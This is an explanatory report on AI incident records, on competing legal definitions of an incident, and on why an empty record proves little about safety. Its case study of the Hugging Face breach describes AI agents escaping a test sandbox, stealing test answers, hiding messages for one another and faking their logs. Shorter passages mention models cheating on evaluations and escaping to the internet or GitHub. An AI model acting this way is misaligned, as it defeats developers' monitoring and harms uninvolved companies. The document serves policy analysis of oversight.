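# Incident records for advanced AI systems and what an absence of recorded harms can establish

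## What is an incident record, and why would an empty one matter?

An incident record is an organised collection of reports about events in which a technology caused harm or nearly did. Airlines, hospitals, drug makers and nuclear power plants have long kept such records. Governments, companies and volunteers have now started keeping them for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of these records are public, while others are held by a regulator or kept within the company that made the model.

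People want incident records for different reasons. Wei and Heim (2025) looked at reporting in nine safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They mention fixing a system so that the same harm does not recur, spotting unforeseen risks, checking whether safeguards work, and pricing insurance. A record can also help hold a company to account for harm it has already done. Few systems try to serve both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine for what they report tend to keep quiet.

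A crash led to the American aviation record. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia in poor visibility when they misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too soon and flew into a mountain. All 92 people on board died (NASA, 2021). Investigators then learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the same mountaintop. That airline, identified in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* as United, had warned its own pilots. But according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing that kind of detail to pilots at other airlines.

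The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, and NASA runs it because NASA is independent of the bodies that investigate and punish. Anyone can file a report. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days will usually escape a fine or suspension. Analysts remove the names, merge reports of the same event into a single entry, and alert whoever can fix the problem, which may be as small as an error on a chart. By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. NASA concedes that no one can know how many crashes this prevented.

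### Incidents, hazards, near misses and exposure

An *incident*, in the sense closest to official usage, is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the working definition adopted by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It covers harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm, or greater harm, but did not.

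Wei and Heim cite one incident in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. If an engineer had cancelled the command in time, it would have been a near miss. An AI agent (a model that acts through software tools without a person approving each step) is a hazard if it has permission to delete the code but has never done so.

Sources differ on whether a near miss is an incident, and this can decide whether a record is empty. Perset and Aranda's OECD definitions classify near misses as hazards, while Wei and Heim count them as incidents, as does NASA. Before the TWA 514 crash, there was one known near miss of the same kind on the Dulles approach. A record of incidents on that approach would include it under NASA's usage but would be empty under the OECD's.

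*Exposure* is the amount of use, counted in runs, users, hours or tasks, during which an incident could have happened. A system with ten incidents in a thousand runs is very different from one with ten in a billion, even though their lists of incidents are equally long.

### The argument from a clean record

One argument about AI safety relies on what is missing from these records. The simplest version is that general-purpose AI is probably safe because more than a billion people use it and nobody has recorded a catastrophe.

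The first premise, that advanced AI systems are widely used, is not in serious doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using leading systems every week at 700 million or more, and the figure has since passed a billion. The argument then infers that no catastrophe has happened because none is recorded, that catastrophes must be rare per unit of use because there has been so much use, and that they will stay rare because they have been rare so far. Most people trust lifts on much the same grounds, having ridden in thousands of them without a fall.

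It matters whether an empty incident record is evidence of safety, because governments and companies could act on it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting too early may entrench rules that do not help, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. Someone who accepts an empty record as evidence of safety already has some data, and it favours waiting. A company could reason the same way when deciding whether to keep a costly safeguard.

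The argument can only be about catastrophes, because people have recorded many everyday harms. Besides the deleted code, Wei and Heim list a $25.6 million financial scam, sexually explicit deepfakes, election disinformation, and help planning attacks with explosives. Even these records are more collections of cases than measurements. Bengio and colleagues call the use of AI in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited.

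A catastrophe is a much larger event. The nearest official term is Perset and Aranda's "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. The records contain no such event, but cases of intermediate severity have been accumulating. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on California's AI law, gives two examples of risks that were recently hypothetical and now have documented cases: models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more consequential.

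### Three ways for a record to be empty

Perhaps nothing happened. This is the reading that the argument needs.

An incident record can also be empty because something happened and nobody noticed. The harm may be hidden, or people may see it without connecting it to an AI system. For example, the victim of a fraudulent phone call may never learn that a model produced the voice. Logs can also go unread. In 2026, several developers searched old test logs and found break-ins that nobody had recorded.

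An empty incident record shows only that no reports reached that particular record. Someone may have noticed a problem but not reported it because they feared for their job, their company preferred silence, or they had nowhere to send a report. The report may also have gone into a different record. In November 1974, United's pilots had a written warning about the Dulles approach and TWA's pilots had none, so a search of TWA's files would have found no warning.

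Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count disease cases. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* uses "under-ascertainment" for sick people who never contact a health service, and "under-reporting" for those who do, but whose illness a doctor misdiagnoses or fails to report. (The distinction above would instead count a misdiagnosed case as unnoticed.) Epidemiologists usually picture the counts as a pyramid, with all cases in the community at the bottom, officially reported cases at the top, and some cases lost at each level on the way up.

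The same idea for AI incidents gives a chain of four factors:

**recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × detection probability × reporting probability**

The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The detection probability is the chance that someone able to report an incident notices it. The reporting probability is the chance that a noticed incident reaches the record. Multiplying all three by the amount of exposure gives the average number of recorded incidents to expect, and the actual count will vary around it.

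Suppose companies run an AI agent a million times, and it causes an incident once in every 10,000 runs. Suppose also that people notice one incident in ten and report one in five of those they notice. There would then be 100 incidents, of which people would notice 10 and report 2. The first row below shows this case, and the other two rows change the assumptions.

| Incident rate | Detection probability | Reporting probability | Incidents | Noticed | Expected in the record |
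|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 10% | 20% | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 1% | 20% | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 5 million runs | 100% | 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second agent is as harmful as the first, but people notice only one incident in a hundred. The third is 500 times safer than the first, and people notice and report everything it does wrong. Both have an expected count of 0.2 recorded incidents. If incidents happen independently of one another, each agent's record stays empty about 82% of the time (e<sup>−0.2</sup> ≈ 0.82). Someone who sees only an empty record cannot tell which of these two agents it belongs to.

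When some cases have been recorded, one can work backwards through the chain to estimate the true number. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* does this by multiplying by 1/x at each level, where x is the probability of passing from that level to the next one up. For the first agent in the table, the combined factor is 1/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50, so two recorded incidents become an estimate of 100. Because the probabilities are uncertain, *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* gives each step a range of possible values, multiplies the ranges together and takes the inverse. An empty record calls for a different kind of reasoning, because multiplying zero by any of these factors still gives zero.

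The two probabilities depend heavily on the kind of event. An airliner crash will not go unnoticed. For smaller events, they depend on how many people are looking and how easily they can report. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, where at least ten other sources supplemented the main one. A single average for "AI incidents" would combine obvious events with ones that almost nobody would notice. The formula also leaves out false reports and duplicates, which can make a record longer than it should be.

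### Why the history is short

Exposure is harder to measure than it looks, because the billion people who use AI have used different models under different conditions. A *deployment history* is the accumulated use of a given model under given conditions, and the leading models have short ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one capability index and has used it to measure how long each model held the top score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days. Some models overtook the previous leader by less than the margin of error, so counting only the clear changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

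A model may not stay available for long after a newer one overtakes it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT about six months later, on 13 February 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, though models removed from the app often stay available to software developers for longer. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June and October 2024, as retired on 22 October 2025, after sixteen and twelve months. These models have so many users that even a few months can include a vast amount of use, but harms that take years to build up would not have time to appear.

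The ways people use AI models also change, sometimes before the models' names do. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and the tasks have grown longer since. An hour of someone asking a chatbot for recipes and an hour of an agent changing files on a company's servers both count as an hour of exposure, though the second offers many more ways to do damage.

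Some use of AI systems is also hidden from the public. Companies train and test their strongest models internally before releasing them, and may keep some for their own work or for a few partners. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), selected partners were already using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix bugs, ahead of any public release, when the company announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Public use of older models, however widespread, adds nothing to the deployment history of a model like that. Its history consists only of what the company and its partners have done with it, and outsiders learn of an incident only if one of them reports it.

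## What counts as an incident?

No definition of an AI incident is generally accepted. Wei and Heim said so in July 2025, and three American states have since adopted another definition. An event may therefore count as an incident in one record but not in another, even if everyone involved noticed it and was willing to report it.

### The main definitions

The OECD's definition is the broadest of the official ones. It covers any event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms already listed. The OECD grades these events by severity. A *serious incident* involves death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Only a *disaster* ranks higher. The OECD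 also grades hazards. A *serious hazard* is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit a case, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm need only be alleged, the editors can list a case before anyone has established that the harm happened or that the AI system caused it.

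Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. This definition closely resembles the OECD's definition of a serious incident, but it omits harm to communities and does not require a breach of rights law to be serious.

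That article covers AI systems, meaning finished products, but not the general-purpose models that are components of them. Article 55 makes companies report serious incidents involving their general-purpose models, but only if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that this duty falls on the company that provides the model and not on the businesses that deploy it. They also criticize the definition for leaving out many harms that are serious by common-sense standards. For general-purpose models, a voluntary Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list and makes clear that harm to health includes harm to mental health.

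The American states took a narrower approach. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, contain the same definition almost word for word. All three laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A *critical safety incident* is any of the following:

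- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

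A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

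Wei and Heim define incidents by their effects. In their scheme, a flaw in a system is a *hazard*. When the flawed system interacts with the outside world, the result is a *situation*, which may lead to a near miss or a harm event. Only near misses and harm events count as incidents, and there is no minimum severity. The scheme excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, such as the theft of a model's weights. The states' definition does cover such a theft if someone gets hurt. Wei and Heim offer theirs as a working definition and do not suggest that a regulator could apply it as it stands.

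### The choices behind the wording

The most consequential choice in defining an incident is whether harm must already have happened. SB 53 required harm in fewer categories before its sponsors amended it. A California Legislature analysis of the bill says the amendments narrowed some categories "to those that actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* traces the phrase "death or bodily injury" to the same late amendments. One strange result is that if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the theft category would not apply until somebody was injured.

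Definitions also differ in how closely the AI system must be tied to the harm. The OECD and EU definitions cover cases where an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. That includes a doctor who trusts a model's wrong reading of a scan and treats the wrong disease, and it can include a fraud in which a criminal uses a cloned voice. The AI Incident Database requires only that an AI system be "implicated". Under the state laws, a frontier model must "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, and providing information that was already public in much the same form does not count.

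Severity thresholds range from none (the OECD's basic incident) to more than 50 casualties. Under the states' categories, a smaller harm can be reportable when a larger one is not. One broken arm is enough if it results from a loss of control. An autonomous cyberattack that cost $900 million and injured nobody would fall below the damage threshold, and would be reportable only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way described above.

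Definitions differ in how clearly they cover events inside the company. The OECD definition includes "development", so a test that goes wrong can be an incident. The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so the duty to report is less certain for an unreleased model. The state laws do not exclude internal use, and California's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident was associated with it. When those laws don't cover an internal event, it is usually because nobody was injured.

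A definition also has to settle what counts as one incident. When Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models in 2026, it counted four runs against one target as a single incident. That is reasonable for counting victims or causes, but someone estimating how often a run goes wrong would count four. The choice also matters legally, because the states' threshold of more than 50 casualties applies to a "single incident". Harm that reaches people one at a time may therefore never meet the threshold, however large the total.

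Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries in the AI Incident Database contain hundreds of instances of a harm and others only one. Before counting anything, they recommend writing out a question that specifies which people or systems to include, what they were exposed to, which harm to count, and over what period. They warn that a question can be too narrow. For example, a search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance would find few cases because it would exclude adults who died the same way and teenagers who survived.

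### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. This was very probably an incident by the OECD's definition and certainly one by Wei and Heim's, because an uninvolved company suffered an intrusion and had to deal with it.

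It is much less clear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the breach against the definition that the three states share, though only California's law was in force at the time. Nobody had died or been injured, and the financial damage was limited, so the categories that require actual harm did not apply. That left deception, which applies only if a breach meets all three of its conditions.

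One condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against their developer. They had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which might qualify. But Arnold and Llerena also saw a more innocent reading, in which the agents simply used every available means of solving the task. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log deceives anyone who relies on it to monitor the system, so this condition now looks much easier to meet.

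The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, so Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met. Their reading is better than the one in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

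KQED describes another test that comes closer to the exclusion. A researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a sealed-off system and get in touch from outside. The model did so, then built a multistep route to the wider internet. The researcher had not asked for that route, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exclusion covers it.

The hardest condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets it. Autonomous hacking skill makes worse outcomes possible, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a break-in with no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. However, the statute lists autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as two of the routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did both, though not on a catastrophic scale. The statute sets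 no baseline for measuring an increase in risk, so careful readers could disagree about whether the breach meets the condition.

California's officials took the narrow view. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Snow spoke before METR's findings about the faked logs came out. Those findings strengthen the case on deception but do little to settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased, and the state can defend its position on that condition alone.

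The Hugging Face breach might have counted as an incident under an earlier version of New York's law. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces that version's definition of "safety incident", which did not require anyone to be hurt. It covered a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", the critical failure of technical controls, unauthorised use, and the theft or escape of model weights, as long as the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The breach easily fits the first two descriptions. OpenAI could still have disputed the evidence of increased risk, but the definition did not require deception or a "material" increase. New York's legislature later repealed that text and replaced it with California's four categories.

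Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024.

### A harm with no date, and a report with no harm

Unlike the breach, which had a beginning and an end, emotional dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks or months and cannot be dated to a particular day. The OECD's phrase "circumstance or series of events" can include it if the person's health suffers. The EU's definition can too if the harm is serious, especially since the Code mentions mental health. The state laws do not cover dependence, and they probably would not cover a suicide that followed it unless a court read "loss of control", which SB 53 does not define, broadly enough to include a chatbot that was still under control in the ordinary sense.

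However broadly an incident is defined, a database can include only the cases that reach it. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news stories favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English and miss slow or diffuse harm. Several families have sued over the suicides of people who had confided in chatbots, often across thousands of messages. Reporters have much more to write about when someone dies than when someone stops seeing friends.

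The same paper attempted to count one harm of this kind, conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Its software found 2 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and estimated that they held 2 instances of the harm. For 2025 it found 12 entries and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the 12 entries described individual people. The other six, which must account for nearly all of the estimated instances, were three safety tests and three composite accounts, one of them based on a warning from the American Psychological Association. Entries rose sixfold and estimated instances at least five-thousandfold, but neither figure measures how much the harm itself grew.

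Incident lists sometimes include warnings. The OECD's monitor, which gathers AI incidents and hazards from news coverage, has listed a risk report as an event. Publishing a report harms nobody and is unlikely to lead to harm, so by the OECD's definitions it is neither an incident nor a hazard, even if the dangers it describes are real hazards. Anyone who measures harm by the number of entries will count the same danger again each time somebody writes about it.

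### Where to set the threshold

One good reason for regulators not to ask for reports of everything is that there would be too many. Suppose a billion people each have ten conversations with a chatbot every week, and one conversation in a million involves a near miss. That makes 10,000 near misses a week, and no state office could investigate them all. The problem is just as bad inside the laboratories. Arnold and Llerena quote METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". If every attempt required a report, the few that mattered would be hard to find.

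Companies also worry about what happens after they report. California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued the company in November 2026. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI had acknowledged its part in the breach without waiting for a legal order, and another company's lawyers could easily conclude that they should report only what the statute plainly requires. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has an incentive to assess less.

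The effort of filing a report is a weaker objection to these particular laws, because a report under SB 53 needs only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and a note of whether it involved internal use. Deciding whether an event qualifies takes more work, and a narrow definition built on disputed terms such as "deceptive techniques" makes the decision harder. Finding out whether a model deceived anyone may take a long investigation.

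Arnold and Llerena argue for a lower threshold. A central reason is that reporting is supposed to produce information, yet the present definition requires a company to have that information before it has a duty to report. And if companies must report only mass casualties or enormous damage, a government will learn little from the reports that it would not learn from the news. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That means unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Model theft and loss of control would count even if no one was harmed.

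To limit the reporting burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that most reports could be periodic, and that companies could combine them and remove identifying details. In an emergency, a company could file a minimal notice and add the details later. The narrow categories in today's laws would still be useful as triggers for fuller and more demanding disclosures. They also want regulators to be able to revise the list, since an event that is surprising this year may be routine the next.

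On 3 August 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI made its own proposal on 21 August, becoming the first major AI developer to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and wants developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. The proposed definition covers conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

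The word "could" would extend the law, which mostly requires actual harm, to possible harm. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. But OpenAI's proposal protects only third parties. KQED reports that OpenAI disclosed a separate escape the same week, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's wording would not cover that escape unless the post exposed somebody's secrets or got past GitHub's own defences. It also would not cover an agent that faked its logs and never left the company's network.

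Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, welcomed the request but pointed out that OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. The state's legislative session was in its last days, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

SB 53's yearly review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but legislators would have to take up the definition of "critical safety incident" on their own initiative. In New York and Illinois, agencies' annual reports may recommend changes to any part of their state's law.

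### What an empty record means under each definition

The table assumes that people notice and report every event that the definition covers, so that only the definition can leave anything out.

| Definition | Must harm have happened? | What an empty record would mean | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | No harm of any listed kind | Near misses and other hazards |
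| AI Incident Database | No | No harm or near harm, even alleged | Flaws that never came close to harming anyone |
| Wei and Heim | No | No harm and no near miss | Flaws that had not yet led to a near miss, and outside attacks on AI systems |
| EU serious incident | Yes | No death, serious harm or breach of rights law involving the models covered | Minor injuries, near misses, and harm from smaller models |
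| Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | Yes, except for deception | No catastrophe, no injury from stolen weights or loss of control, and no deception that materially raised catastrophic risk | Theft of weights without injury, break-ins at other companies, and slow harm to any number of people |

So many people use AI that, under the broad definitions, a year without a single recorded near miss would suggest that reporting had broken down. Under the states' definition, we would expect an empty register in almost any year without a catastrophe, even if models were regularly breaking into other companies' computers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. In effect, the legislature had created a register that it expected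 to start out empty.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could list no incidents even though the Hugging Face breach and the similar break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed took place, because, according to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover them.

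## Who records incidents, and what do the records hold?

Almost everything the public can look up about AI incidents began as a news story. Volunteers and the OECD collect these stories in open databases. Regulators in Europe and California also take reports directly from companies but keep those reports confidential.

### The public databases

People submit links to the AI Incident Database, usually to news articles but sometimes to court filings, academic papers or social media posts, and an editor decides whether each one describes a distinct incident. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database held 1,460 incidents in about June 2026 and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors come across incidents in articles rather than searching for them, so the contents of the database depend heavily on what those 123 people happen to read.

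The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger and mostly automatic. A news-monitoring service groups articles that seem to cover the same event, and language models label each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. At about the same date, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may count one event more than once if articles about it appear more than four days apart. For example, it could record a death, a lawsuit over it months later and the eventual settlement as three incidents.

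AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions, which its editors filter. It covers simpler algorithms as well as AI, and its entries describe how organisations responded. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,478 entries from it. That number is best treated as a minimum, not an official total.

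The team behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity of harm. The tracker is useful for analysis, but it adds no cases of its own, so counting it as a fourth source would count the same incidents twice.

In *Whose Risks Count?* (September 2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined the three databases that gather their own cases. They checked whether each OECD report described actual harm and merged entries about the same event, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC supplied 2,872 of these, and the OECD monitor added 6,129. The OECD figure is a third lower than the monitor's own count of incidents about three months earlier, partly because the other two databases already had some of the events. Much of the remaining difference was probably repeats and reports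 in which nobody had come to harm.

### Reports that companies must file

In the EU, reports of serious incidents involving general-purpose models go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Act requires companies to file them "without undue delay", and the voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. A company that has signed the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

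The AI Office provides a template for these reports. Under the Code, a report should cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and the root cause. While the Code was still a draft, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) pointed out that the EU had not explained how to analyse a root cause or what information to use.

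Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to national authorities. The deadline is normally fifteen days, but it is ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for most systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. On that timetable, Article 73 would produce few reports before the end of 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports on models and reports on high-risk systems go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody is required to combine or publish them.

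California's reporting duty took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the duty, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, known as Cal OES. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, Cal OES invites the public to use the same confidential portal as the developers. Large developers must also send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The text of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, restricts access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The law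 also exempts incident reports from public records requests.

Few members of the public may use the portal. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with a product complained to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency only 10%. Someone harmed by a chatbot will probably complain to the company behind the app, if they complain at all.

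California has not published any totals yet because its first annual summary is due in 2027. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), companies disclosed dozens of "loss-of-control" incidents in 2026, but it is unclear whether they had to report any of that year's incidents to the state. In December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would make companies disclose such incidents. It would also lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one.

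New York and Illinois have also passed reporting requirements, but neither state's takes effect until 1 January 2027 (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). For now, neither state has any reports because nobody has to file them. New York will require reports within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI incident reports as of May 2026. Wei and Heim, however, count China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government and give users a way to report problems. Whether this counts as incident reporting depends on how much of the illegal content is harmful rather than merely forbidden.

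The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a private agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The members agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. How much they have shared is unclear.

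### Seven ways to compare reporting systems

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven design choices: its goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how far a risk must have developed before it counts, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. The table lists these choices for the AI records and for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

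| Design choice | Public AI databases | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Aviation's ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mostly accountability | Evidence for policy, and accountability | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | The public or news software, to editors or the OECD | Companies, to regulators | Developers and the public, to Cal OES | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights and security | Safety and rights, plus security under the Code | Safety and security | Safety |
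| How far the risk has developed | Harm, near harm and, at the OECD, hazards | Serious harm | Mostly severe harm | Mostly near misses and unsafe conditions |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes | Yes for developers | No |
| Reporter's identity | Named or anonymous | Known to the regulator | Confidential | Confidential, then removed |
| What happens afterwards | Publication | Possible investigation, no duty to publish | Anonymised annual summary | Safety alerts and anonymised publication |

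A company that reports an incident to California gets no protection from penalties comparable to what ASRS offers pilots, and its report may give the attorney general initial evidence for a case against it. The FAA also sought the aviation industry's support by consulting it early in the design of ASRS.

Wei and Heim regard ASRS as the model of a voluntary system but doubt that it would transfer easily to AI. American railways tried to copy it, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete hard and are reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes jointly with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

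Mandatory reporting can work where companies would not report voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, file about 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the American regulator's database of problems with drugs and medical devices. But companies look for loopholes. Some American states did not require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies then stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. California could have a similar problem, because a company can argue in many ways that an event falls outside SB 53's definition.

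In aviation, airlines must report serious accidents, and pilots can voluntarily report mistakes that nearly caused one. AI has the beginnings of mandatory reporting but very little voluntary reporting. An engineer at an AI company who sees an agent almost delete a customer's data can tell a manager, but California's portal is not meant for near misses like that.

### What companies disclose themselves

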